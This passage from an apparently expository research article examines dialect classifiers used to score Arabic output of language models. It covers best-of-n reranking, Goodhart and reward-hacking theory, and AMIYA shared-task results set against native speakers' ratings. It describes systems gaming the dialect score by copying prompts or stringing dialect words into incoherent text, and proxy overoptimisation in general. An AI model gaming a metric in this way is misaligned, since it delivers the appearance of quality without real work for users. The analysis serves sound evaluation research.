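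A reranker could use such a model in place of the NADI probability, and the countries' scores would no longer have to sum to a fixed total. However, Mekky and colleagues count MSA sentences as acceptable in every dialect. If their model replaced the NADI classifier in ADI2, the metric would depend on ALDi alone to keep MSA answers from ranking first.

### Loopholes and patches

Robinson and colleagues delete copies of the user's prompt from outputs before they compute ADI2, to stop models from scoring well by repeating it. This doesn't remove close paraphrases, which would keep most of the prompt's dialect features without answering it.

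The NADI model also assigns a country to text that isn't Arabic, even an English sentence. Robinson and colleagues therefore run a language identifier first in both AL-QASIDA and AMIYA, and give a score of 0 to anything it does not recognise as Arabic. Many people, especially in the Maghreb, write their dialect in Latin letters, which the identifier may not recognise as Arabic, so some real dialect may unfairly score 0.

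Neither patch deals with incoherent text full of dialect words, which calls for a separate measure of fluency or meaning.

The AMIYA organisers also used ALDi to build part of the test. In one of their sources, many prompts labelled as dialect were in MSA, so the organisers kept only those with an ALDi score above 0.5, and a native speaker checked some of the remaining prompts. This was a sensible way to clean the data, but it excludes dialect prompts that ALDi fails to detect.

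### Do the classifiers work on machine-written text?

The accuracy figures so far are for text that people wrote. A reranker applies the classifiers to text from a language model, which may be longer or more formal than tweets, or strange in ways that tweets are not.

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) adapted language models to Australian, Indian and Northern British English and trained a classifier to recognise the variety of their output. On held-out human text, the classifier's F1 averaged 0.766 across the varieties, about as good as the NADI model on the AMIYA sentences. But it labelled nearly all of the models' Northern British output Australian. Painter and colleagues attribute this to the training texts, in which the varieties also differed in register (the level of formality and the type of text). For Northern British, they replaced the classifier with human readers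 and another language model.

A reranker built on that classifier would have been nearly useless for Northern British. It would still have returned a top candidate every time, but that would just have been the one the classifier scored as least Australian.

The NADI model might have a similar problem, since it learned from a single type of text. A developer could check fairly cheaply by having native speakers label a few hundred of the generating model's outputs and comparing their labels with the classifier's.

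### Is more dialectal better?

Best-of-*n* selection assumes that a higher score is always better. This would be doubtful even with a perfect classifier, because people who write naturally in dialect do not use as much of it as they can.

Arabic speakers mix dialect and MSA according to the subject. In his last speech during the Tunisian revolution, President Ben Ali switched to Tunisian Arabic, but ALDi gave many of his sentences only middling scores. Keleg and colleagues suggest this was probably because he kept using formal terms. A Syrian explaining how to renew a passport would presumably also use the official words for forms and fees. A reranker would rank a candidate higher if it avoided those words, even if it was harder to follow at the passport office.

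On the newer scale that Abdul-Mageed and colleagues gave their raters, the highest score is clearly the wrong goal for most answers. Ordinary colloquial language that everyone in society accepts and understands counts as 2/3, and only text with expressions that some people do not accept or understand counts as 1. ALDi was trained on older ratings, where "mostly dialectal" was the top level, so it can give ordinary dialect a score of 1.

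In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of a range of English dialects, including linguists, to rate the grammatical features listed in a standard atlas of English varieties. For each feature, the annotators rated how common it is in the dialect and whether a model should use it. They said that models should not reproduce up to 90% of the features, depending on the dialect. All of them agreed, for example, that people often say "like" as a filler ("I am, like, really tired") and that a model should not.

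Some of the rejected features are out of date. Irish annotators called "thou" archaic when an earlier system put it into a supposedly Irish sentence. The 90% figure therefore covers both features people no longer use and features they use but do not want from a machine. It applies only to grammar, and Oh and colleagues still had their system adopt local vocabulary and spelling. Annotators found its dialogues more natural than those of earlier methods in 98.8% of comparisons, although the vocabulary and spelling may explain part of that.

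The result may not carry over fully to Arabic. MSA is nobody's native language, so an Arabic answer that avoids dialect grammar could sound stiff in a way that a standard English answer would not. But the result suggests that speakers can want a dialectal answer without wanting every feature of the dialect.

The country classifier probably pushes in the wrong direction here. It is an inference, not something that any of these teams measured, but a classifier that must pick one country should reward stereotyped markers over natural wording that several countries share. Consider two equally correct Syrian answers, again with invented scores:

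| Answer | ALDi | NADI (Syria) | ADI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wording, equally normal in Jordan, Lebanon and Palestine | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The same content with as many Syrian-only words as possible | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Many Syrians would find the first answer more natural, but the second scores four times as high. The regional score would narrow the gap by giving the first answer 0.65, but the second would still win because its ALDi is higher.

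Natural sentences often contain few obvious dialect markers. In 2025, Keleg and colleagues searched their sentences for 271 words and phrases that an earlier project had listed as distinctively Egyptian. Of the 287 sentences that Egyptian speakers accepted as valid, only 36 contained any of these markers. The markers were also not very distinctive, since 24 of the 60 sentences that contained one were not valid Egyptian.

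## Why can choosing the top-scoring output make outputs worse?

A classifier that makes mistakes can still be useful if not too many of them are among the highest scores. Best-of-*n* returns the top-scoring candidate, so how well the score tracks quality at the very top of the ranking matters more than how well it does on average. Depending on how well it tracks quality there, selection can improve quality, reduce it from *n* = 2 onward, or improve it for small *n* and reduce it for large *n*.

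### How far does selection move the output?

Suppose a model answered the same prompt an unlimited number of times. Each answer would have a rank *u* from 0 to 1, the share of answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, a randomly sampled answer is equally likely to have any rank.

Best-of-*n* returns an answer ranked below *u* only if all *n* candidates rank below *u*, which happens with probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>. The winner's rank therefore has density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> and average *n*/(*n* + 1). With 20 candidates, the average is 20/21, or about 0.95. The winner then comes from the top 5% of the model's answers 64% of the time, and from the bottom half about once in a million prompts.

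Researchers usually measure the size of this shift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that the system returns, one asks how many times more likely best-of-*n* is to return it than the model alone is to write it. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. An answer of rank *u* has a ratio of *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and averaging the logarithm over all winners gives

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

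At *n* = 20, the divergence is 2.05 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Best-of-20 therefore typically makes the answers it returns about *e*<sup>2.05</sup> ≈ 7.7 times as likely as before.

| Candidates | Winner's average rank | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's score above average, if scores are normal (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 1.87 |
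| 100 | 0.99 | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 3.24 |

The divergence formula is exact only if the model never gives the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is otherwise an upper limit. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as *n* increases. For long answers the error is negligible. If no single answer has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the formula is off by less than 0.01 nats at *n* = 20. For a phrase as short as "Where is the station?", a model may well write the same translation several times in 20 tries, which leaves fewer distinct translations to choose from.

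The divergence measures only how strongly the system selects, so it does not depend on what the score measures. Ranking long answers by ADI2, by a perfect Moroccan reader's judgement or alphabetically would move the output equally far, whether or not it improved the answers.

### What happens to the qualities the score leaves out?

The effect on any other quality, such as accuracy of meaning, depends on how that quality varies with the score. The simplest case is one in which score and quality are jointly normal across the candidates for one prompt, with a correlation of ρ. Each standard deviation of extra score then goes with ρ standard deviations of extra quality, on average. The winner's score is *m*<sub>*n*</sub> standard deviations above the mean, where *m*<sub>*n*</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal values (the last column of the table), so

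expected change in quality = ρ × *m*<sub>*n*</sub> standard deviations

Suppose the accuracy of a model's translations has a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100 and a correlation of −0.3 with ADI2. Best-of-20 then lowers accuracy by 0.3 × 1.87 × 10 = 5.6 points, and best-of-100 lowers it by 7.5. So a mild negative correlation is enough to make outputs worse, even if the classifier makes no errors. With a correlation of +0.3, accuracy would rise by the same amounts. Each added candidate would help less, since the first 20 would raise accuracy by 5.6 points and the next 80 by only 1.9, but adding candidates would never lower accuracy.

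Reranking's effect on translation accuracy depends on how accuracy correlates with dialect score among candidates for a single prompt. This correlation can have the opposite sign from the one among systems. A strong model may write better dialect and translate more accurately than a weak one, yet its most dialectal attempt at a given sentence may stray furthest from the source. Alali and Issam did not measure the correlation within prompts.

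A loss on one quality can also be worth accepting. Suppose ADI2 has a correlation of 0.7 with how dialectal a reader finds the text and −0.3 with accuracy, and the reader values a standard deviation of each equally. Best-of-20 then raises the total by (0.7 − 0.3) × 1.87, or about 0.75. A reader who cared three times as much about accuracy would be worse off.

ADI2 scores run from 0 to 1 and are not normally distributed, but this matters less than it may seem because best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores. One could transform any set of scores to fit a normal distribution without changing their order, and the same outputs would win. The assumption that matters is that average quality changes linearly with the transformed score, even at the highest scores.

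### The winner's curse

In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) applies the idea to best-of-*n*. A candidate can win because it is good or because its score is too high. The more candidates there are, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its quality.

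If the score equals quality plus independent noise, and both are normal, the winner keeps only part of its apparent advantage:

share that is real = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this result. If quality and scoring error have equal variances, half of the top output's scoring advantage comes from error. The top-scoring of 20 outputs would score 2.64 standard deviations of quality above average, but would be only 1.32 better.

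The curse also occurs outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a type of model used to control robots, and found that choosing from more candidates increasingly favoured those with overoptimistic scores.

The curse makes the chosen output fall short of its score, but this kind of noise alone cannot explain why quality would fall. In the example, the winner is still 1.32 standard deviations better than a random pick, and more candidates would improve it further.

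### How can a gain turn into a loss?

For output quality to rise and then fall as *n* grows, the classifier must give some bad outputs the highest scores. Suppose 1% of a model's samples are nonsense, such as strings of dialect words that don't form a coherent sentence, and these always get the highest score. Best-of-*n* then returns nonsense whenever at least one of the *n* samples is nonsense, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

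Suppose also that the score ranks all other samples perfectly. Nonsense has a quality of 0, and a sensible sample's quality is its rank among all sensible samples, from 0 to 1. The average quality of the output is then 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> × *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Candidates | Chance of returning nonsense | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.78 |
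| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

Output quality peaks at 9 or 10 candidates. By 70 candidates, the top-scoring output is worse on average than a single random sample. The top score keeps rising as candidates are added, so a developer who watched only the score would think the outputs were steadily improving.

Ordinary checks could easily miss the problem. Across random samples from this model, the correlation between score rank and quality is 0.94, which would look excellent in an evaluation. A developer who read 100 random samples would have a 37% chance of seeing no nonsense. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) argues that, in general, such tests are insufficient because they may not reveal how a measure behaves once a system optimises it.

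The peak is near 1/√*p* candidates, where *p* is the share of samples that are nonsense. It would be at 3 candidates if 10% of samples were nonsense and at about 31 if 0.1% were.

Khalaf and colleagues produced the same pattern in an experiment. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set each response's proxy score equal to its true score, except in the top few percent, where they reversed the relationship. As *n* increased, true quality rose and then fell.

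Bad outputs can also win without all scoring at the top. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the case in which right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores. Selection helps and then harms if right answers score higher on average (μ<sub>*c*</sub> > μ<sub>*w*</sub>) but the scores of wrong answers vary more (σ<sub>*w*</sub> > σ<sub>*c*</sub>). In a large enough set, the best wrong answer overtakes the best right one. This happens at roughly

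*n*\* = exp[(μ<sub>*c*</sub> − μ<sub>*w*</sub>)² / 2(σ<sub>*w*</sub> − σ<sub>*c*</sub>)²]

If right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the turnover comes at about 7 candidates. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 3,000. Off-topic answers in dialect could plausibly have more variable scores than useful ones, since a reply that doesn't have to explain passport forms can be colloquial to any degree.

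### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds, according to what makes the proxy diverge from the goal.

Regressional Goodhart, or the winner's curse, occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this kind of Goodhart is the easiest to handle because one can estimate how much of a high score is noise and discount it.

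In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones, as in the nonsense example. The learned relationship may have been too simple all along but accurate enough over the usual range, or a different process may take over past a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. A dialect score could fail in both ways. ALDi responds strongly to a single Egyptian negation, which is a crude rule that mostly works on newspaper comments. A string of disconnected dialect words is unlike anything in the human-written texts the two classifiers learned from.

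Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. A reranker doesn't alter any text, so it cannot cause this, but a program that inserted Syrian words into finished answers could. Gao and colleagues use the term "causal" more loosely. They would include a case where long answers are selected because length tends to accompany informativeness. Manheim and Garrabrant would count that case as regressional or extremal, since nobody intervened.

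Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A competition that scores entries by ADI2 gives teams a reason to select outputs by ADI2, and any resulting distortion would count as adversarial Goodhart even if every team acted in good faith.

If the more dialectal candidates already tend to be the less accurate ones, choosing the top-scoring output lowers accuracy. This case doesn't fit well under any of the four Goodhart variants. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship under optimisation, but here accuracy falls because the relationship holds.

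### Does it matter how large the errors can get?

Much of the theory concerns how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and examines the true quality of outputs that score above a very high threshold.

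If the error has light enough tails, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has heavy tails and quality has much lighter ones, average quality returns to its level without selection, because a huge error is far more likely than hugely high quality. Nearly every extreme score is then due to error alone, so the outputs with those scores are no better on average than randomly picked ones. Strong selection is useless in this case, but it does not make average quality worse than it would be without selection.

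*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* reaches a compatible result for errors that follow a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution. If the error has a thicker tail than quality does, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top-scoring outputs.

Kwa and colleagues also checked two reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they will prefer. They had the models score tens of thousands of sequences, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests and ambiguous in one, which suggests light-tailed errors. In theory, if such errors are independent of quality, selecting for higher scores should keep improving quality. But Gao and colleagues had found that quality falls, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

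In one thought experiment, middling outputs get large random scoring errors, while very good and very bad outputs get none. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs, because only those can be overrated enough to reach the top. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

ADI2 scores have fixed limits, but these do little to protect reranking. Kwa and colleagues note that such limits prevent the worst heavy-tailed case, but their remark concerns training, where the size of the score matters. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so the nonsense example works just as well if the nonsense scores 0.99 and everything else scores less.

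According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), how quality varies with rank among the highest-scoring outputs determines whether best-of-*n* results can get worse as *n* grows. The closer the faults are to the top, the more candidates it takes for them to matter. Faults in the top 1% matter little with 5 candidates and a great deal with 100. On the PPE benchmark, the paper found such faults mainly in code generation, so the same method can be safe for one task and harmful for another.

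### Is the fall inevitable?

Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem about the path that true quality can take as selection gets stronger, and call it "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Reward hacking is the usual term in this literature for proxy gaming. Let *q*(*u*) be the average true quality of outputs with rank *u*. The expected quality under best-of-*n* is then

*f*(*n*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *q*(*u*) *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*u*

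The theorem has three conditions:

- Stronger selection must always favour the higher-ranked of any two outputs more than weaker selection does. Best-of-*n* meets this condition, since it multiplies the relative chance of two outputs by (*u*<sub>2</sub>/*u*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which grows with *n* if *u*<sub>2</sub> is the higher rank.
- The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with *n* must increase with its rank. For best-of-*n*, that rate is 1/*n* + ln *u*, which does.
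- True quality must have an upper and a lower limit, as a rating from 1 to 5 has.

So *f* either moves in only one direction or changes direction exactly once, depending on the slope of *q* at the two ends of the ranking.

| Course of true quality as *n* grows | Quality at the bottom of the ranking | Quality at the top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises with score, or is flat | Rises with score, or is flat |
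| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | Rises | Falls |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | Falls | Rises |
| Steady decline | Falls, or is flat | Falls, or is flat |

Under the theorem, quality cannot keep going up and down, so a developer who finds a peak knows it is the only one. The theorem does not show that reward hacking is inevitable, because one of the four courses is steady improvement.

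Even this is too strong as published, because a limit on quality is not enough. Suppose quality is 1 for ranks up to 0.37, 0 from there to 0.905, 1 again up to 0.99, and 0 above that. The average quality of the output is then 0.46 at *n* = 1, 0.28 at *n* = 3, 0.69 at *n* = 30 and 0.01 at *n* = 500, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a rule for fixed functions to one that changes with *n*. The conclusion holds if *q* itself changes direction at most once along the ranking, which seems a reasonable guess for many scores.

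The mathematics covers every positive value of *n*, but a real system starts at 1. If quality peaks at a low rank, the turning point of *f* can lie below 1, so users see only the decline.

As *n* grows, different qualities of the selected outputs can change in different ways. Naturalness might rise while selection removes MSA, then fall once selection starts to favour outputs overloaded with local expressions. Accuracy might decline from the start if the model translates best into MSA, or fall and then rise if the model handles both MSA and full dialect well but garbles mixtures of the two. Whether reranking works at a given *n* therefore depends on which quality matters, or how several are weighed.

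### What did experiments find?

In the classic measurement of this effect, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters, who were too expensive for the number of comparisons needed, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and validated smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they selected answers by a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

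As *n* increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-*n* followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it then falls. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

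The gain can decline slowly as *n* grows. If such a curve peaked at 20 candidates, the gain would not disappear until about 9,700, because it reaches zero at twice the peak's distance, which means four times the divergence. In the nonsense example, the gain disappears by 70 candidates. So the fitted curve describes the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested, not best-of-*n* in general.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better results and a smaller fall, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

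One weakness of this design is that the gold model is itself only a proxy for people. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solve school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among its solutions. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. These results leave little doubt that the fall is real, though a penalty for unusual-looking answers prevented most of it in mathematics.

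Gao and colleagues found that the curve follows a slightly different formula in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on the proxy's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain.

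Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for the effect of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. Its experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest gain a proxy could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6.

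Aouad and colleagues also prove that if quality is normally distributed, no method with a divergence of *K* can raise it by more than √(2*K*) standard deviations. For best-of-20 the limit is 2.02, and selecting with a perfect score would raise quality by 1.87. So when the score is good, best-of-*n* raises quality by nearly as much as its divergence allows, and the same efficiency makes it harmful when the score is bad. The quality scores in their data were not quite normal, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts they examined closely.

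### Where is the peak for a dialect score?

Nobody has measured how quality changes with *n* under a dialect score, so it is unknown whether the Maastricht system's 20 candidates are too many, too few or about right. The peaks that other teams found for reward models are a poor guide, because a reward model scores an answer as a reply to its prompt and ADI2 doesn't use the prompt. Its link with adherence may therefore be weak or negative from the start, in which case adherence has no peak. A peak in naturalness seems likely because ADI2 favours distinctive local words, but it could be anywhere from 5 candidates to 500.

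The *n* at which quality peaks probably also differs between dialects and between models. The country classifier is less reliable for Palestinian than for Moroccan, so its errors may start to dominate the selection at a smaller *n* for Palestinian. If a model copies prompts or piles up dialect words in 1% of its samples, quality could already be declining at *n* = 20, whereas a model that never writes nonsense leaves none for the reranker to select. Native speakers would have to rate the top-scoring outputs at several values of *n* to locate the peak, because a random sample of outputs contains too few of the top-ranked ones.

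## Do people judge the high-scoring systems to be better?

People often do not judge the high-scoring systems to be better. Native speakers rated answers from all six AMIYA teams, and in four of the five dialects they rated the system with the highest official ADI2 as the least fluent. That system never had the best adherence either. The Maastricht system, the only one that reranked its outputs by ADI2, did well in Moroccan and poorly in Syrian and Saudi.

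### How AMIYA tested the systems

Robinson and colleagues ran the competition for VarDial, a workshop on closely related languages and dialects that met in March 2026. There were 45 entries, counting each model once for every dialect it was submitted for. All but one entry used only the organisers' training data, though teams could start from any open model.

The test had four kinds of prompt for each dialect. Between 141 and 649 came from Palm, a collection of Arabic prompts for language models. Another 200 used wiki text and 200 used travel phrases, each inserted into an instruction in the dialect. The last 220 were in English and asked for an answer in the dialect. The systems also had to translate between the dialect, MSA and English.

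Three native speakers who helped write the overview then rated 100 answers per dialect from each team's main system, 25 for each kind of request. One rated Moroccan, one Egyptian and Saudi, and one Syrian and Palestinian. They scored adherence from 1 (request not fulfilled at all) to 3 (completely fulfilled), and fluency from 1 to 5, where 5 means indistinguishable from native text.

The raters had no scale for dialect. An answer in flawless MSA could get a 5 for fluency, because that scale accepted coherent text in either DA or MSA. The ratings therefore cover much of what ADI2 leaves out, but they don't show which system a Syrian or a Saudi would have preferred overall. *Alexandria* (2026), a dataset for translation into Arabic dialects, had raters score meaning and dialect separately. Under its rules, if the request was for Moroccan, a correct MSA translation gets 5 out of 5 for meaning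 and only 1 or 2 for dialect.

The official ADI2 also covers translations into the dialect, which make up roughly 40% to 50% of the outputs and which nobody rated. The table therefore also gives the plain average of each system's ADI2 across the four kinds of request that the raters saw.

| Dialect | Team | Official ADI2 | ADI2 without translations | Adherence (1–3) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
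| Moroccan | NUS-IDS | 70.1% | 67.5% | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| | Maastricht | 67.9% | 73.1% | 1.97 | 3.37 |
| | MBZUAI | 56.9% | 60.2% | 2.04 | 3.20 |
| | Aladdin-FTI | 37.8% | 30.8% | 1.78 | 3.15 |
| Egyptian | NUS-IDS | 62.9% | 66.2% | 1.92 | 2.22 |
| | MBZUAI | 44.5% | 51.3% | 2.07 | 3.59 |
| | Aladdin-FTI | 15.2% | 9.8% | 1.80 | 2.77 |
| Palestinian | NUS-IDS | 12.2% | 10.3% | 1.17 | 2.40 |
| | MBZUAI | 9.5% | 13.1% | 1.61 | 3.48 |
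| | Aladdin-FTI | 7.4% | 6.5% | 1.17 | 2.68 |
| | BYU | 5.4% | 7.5% | 1.26 | 2.99 |
| Syrian | Maastricht | 38.9% | 45.0% | 1.15 | 2.63 |
| | SDNLP | 28.0% | 31.9% | 1.12 | 2.93 |
| | Aladdin-FTI | 21.5% | 10.6% | 1.12 | 2.44 |
| | MBZUAI | 17.8% | 17.2% | 1.62 | 3.43 |
| | NUS-IDS | 10.2% | 6.0% | 1.18 | 2.46 |
| Saudi | Maastricht | 46.4% | 47.3% | 1.12 | 2.38 |
| | MBZUAI | 10.1% | 9.4% | 2.10 | 3.37 |
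| | NUS-IDS | 7.3% | 5.4% | 2.05 | 2.83 |
| | Aladdin-FTI | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.66 | 3.15 |

### Good and bad ratings at the same score

The top two Moroccan systems had nearly the same official ADI2 but very different fluency ratings. NUS-IDS, which trained its model to write text that a dialect classifier would accept, averaged 1.43, close to the bottom of the scale. Maastricht averaged 3.37, the best of the four teams. An average of 100 ratings that typically vary by a point has a standard error of 0.1, so Maastricht's lead over MBZUAI could be chance, but its lead over NUS-IDS is far too large to be.

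Maastricht had by far the highest ADI2 in Syrian and Saudi but did very badly on adherence. Its Syrian answers averaged 1.15 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least 85% of them got the lowest mark. At least 88% of its Saudi answers did too. Nearly all of the answers in both dialects failed to do any part of what the prompt asked.

The official scores somewhat exaggerate the conflict between dialect and fluency because they include translations. NUS-IDS owes its official lead in Moroccan to translations, and Maastricht had the higher ADI2 there on the kinds of request that people rated. When only those kinds of request are counted, the system with the highest ADI2 was the most fluent in Moroccan and Palestinian, the least fluent in Egyptian and Saudi, and in the middle in Syrian. The ratings fit a weak relationship between ADI2 and fluency better than a reliable link between high ADI2 and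 bad writing.

MBZUAI had the best adherence in every dialect and the best fluency in all but Moroccan, usually with a middling ADI2. The team tried 12 open models and chose its final ones by their average across dialect and translation scores (Gaber, Allam and colleagues, 2026, *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026*). It also trained them on several thousand synthetic requests with answers, which may explain much of its lead in adherence. Some of its lead in fluency may come from writing MSA, which the fluency scale did not penalise. It probably seldom wrote recognisably Saudi answers, since its ADI2 on the Saudi requests was only about 9%.

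How raters define fluency can change a ranking like this. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), native Saudi speakers rated models on dialect, fluency or naturalness, and adherence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 28% for dialect and 31% for fluency, and AceGPT, an Arabic-centred model, scored 29% and 32%. These raters seem to have treated an answer in the wrong variety as unnatural. Raters using that standard might have scored MBZUAI's Saudi answers much lower.

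### What the annotators saw

The raters' remarks in the AMIYA overview explain some of the low marks. The Egyptian rater found that NUS-IDS mixed words from several dialects in sentences that were only partly coherent. The Moroccan rater often found the system's answers hard to understand and noted that they drifted away from Moroccan. Yet ADI2 ranked the same system first for Moroccan, so the classifiers' scores conflicted with a native speaker's judgment of the dialect itself.

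For Saudi, the Maastricht system wrote phrases that people use in conversation but did not form coherent sentences. Other systems had the same trouble with local idioms, using plenty of Saudi vocabulary without producing anything meaningful, while the MBZUAI system made up confident explanations.

One Syrian prompt asked, "What is Syrian sfiha?" Sfiha is a well-known Levantine dish, but its name also means a plate or sheet, and the NUS-IDS and Aladdin-FTI systems wrote about tectonic plates. SDNLP's mostly repeated the question, and MBZUAI's answered with a question mark. Only Maastricht's system recognised sfiha as a food, but its answer reads like a scrap of dialogue. It mentions the smell of someone's cooking, includes a question about how much sfiha a person called Amjad eats, and ends with the speaker not being hungry. The answer is colloquial and roughly on topic, but it doesn't explain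 what sfiha is.

The training data may explain this. Alali and Issam trained the Syrian system to translate using 120,600 sentence pairs from film and television subtitles, so it could well answer a question with a line of dialogue. If some of its 20 candidates were explanations close to MSA and others were lines like this one, a reranker that used only ADI2 would select the dialogue. This explanation is a guess, since nobody published the candidates that the system discarded.

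The overview probably swapped two scores in this example. It gives the Maastricht answer a fluency of 1 and an adherence of 3, which would mean that the answer fulfilled the request completely. The overview's Moroccan example seems to contain the same error, since it gives the Maastricht answer an adherence of 5 on a scale that ends at 3. That answer gave structured, useful advice in Moroccan on how a corporate lawyer could launch an AI startup, so 5 was presumably its fluency.

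The raters mention copying the prompt mainly for Aladdin-FTI and SDNLP, neither of which came first in any dialect. They criticize the top scorers for incoherent sentences, mixed dialects and answers that don't address the request.

In the overview's own results, Aladdin-FTI had the lowest ADI2 in Moroccan, Egyptian and Saudi among the systems that people rated, yet the overview uses it as the example of a high dialect score with poor adherence. Maastricht's Saudi system is a much better example, so the general point that the two can occur together still holds.

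### Does dialect cost fluency in ordinary outputs?

AL-QASIDA found no sign that people judge the high-scoring systems to be better. Robinson and colleagues had two Egyptian speakers and one Syrian speaker rate outputs from GPT-4o, Command-R+ and the base version of Command-R+. The raters saw the answers in random order, and the averages cover 50 prompts per model. Unlike the AMIYA raters, they also scored dialect, from 1 for pure MSA or the wrong dialect to 5 for text highly typical of the requested dialect.

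None of the models showed a significant negative correlation between fluency and dialect. The only correlation with a *p*-value below 0.2 was positive (0.49), for the base model's Egyptian outputs. Robinson and colleagues concluded that when models do write dialect, they can do so with no perceptible loss of fluency.

The test could have missed a modest loss, because with 50 outputs a correlation has to reach about 0.28 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. GPT-4o and Command-R+ also answered mostly in the wrong variety, which left few dialectal answers to compare. Still, the test would probably have detected a drop as steep as the one NUS-IDS showed in Moroccan.

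*Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* also suggests that a model can write in dialect and still follow the request. Its best model, a version of ALLaM fine-tuned for Saudi dialect, scored 69% for dialect, 75% for fluency and 92% for adherence. The unadapted Llama model scored 73% for adherence. Each rater read only 40 prompts per model, and the two models differ in more than the fine-tuning. Even so, these results make it hard to attribute Maastricht's Saudi adherence score of 1.12 to the dialect itself.

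The AL-QASIDA and AMIYA findings are compatible because teams in the AMIYA competition pushed for dialect, while the models in AL-QASIDA answered without that push. Dialect words in a model's training text mostly occur inside dialect sentences, so a model that writes in Egyptian on its own tends to use Egyptian grammar as well as Egyptian words. Its answer is also about as fluent as any other. In such outputs, a high dialect score is a fair sign of real Egyptian writing.

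Once someone selects or trains for the score, it can also rise because outputs contain strings of dialect words that don't form sentences. The raters in AL-QASIDA probably saw few such texts, if any, so their ratings are weak evidence of how people would judge high-scoring systems once these texts become common.

Reranking can only make the model's rare failures more frequent. Training can do more damage because it can teach the model to write in ways it never did before, and we couldn't detect these from correlations in the original outputs.

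### The same model with more dialect

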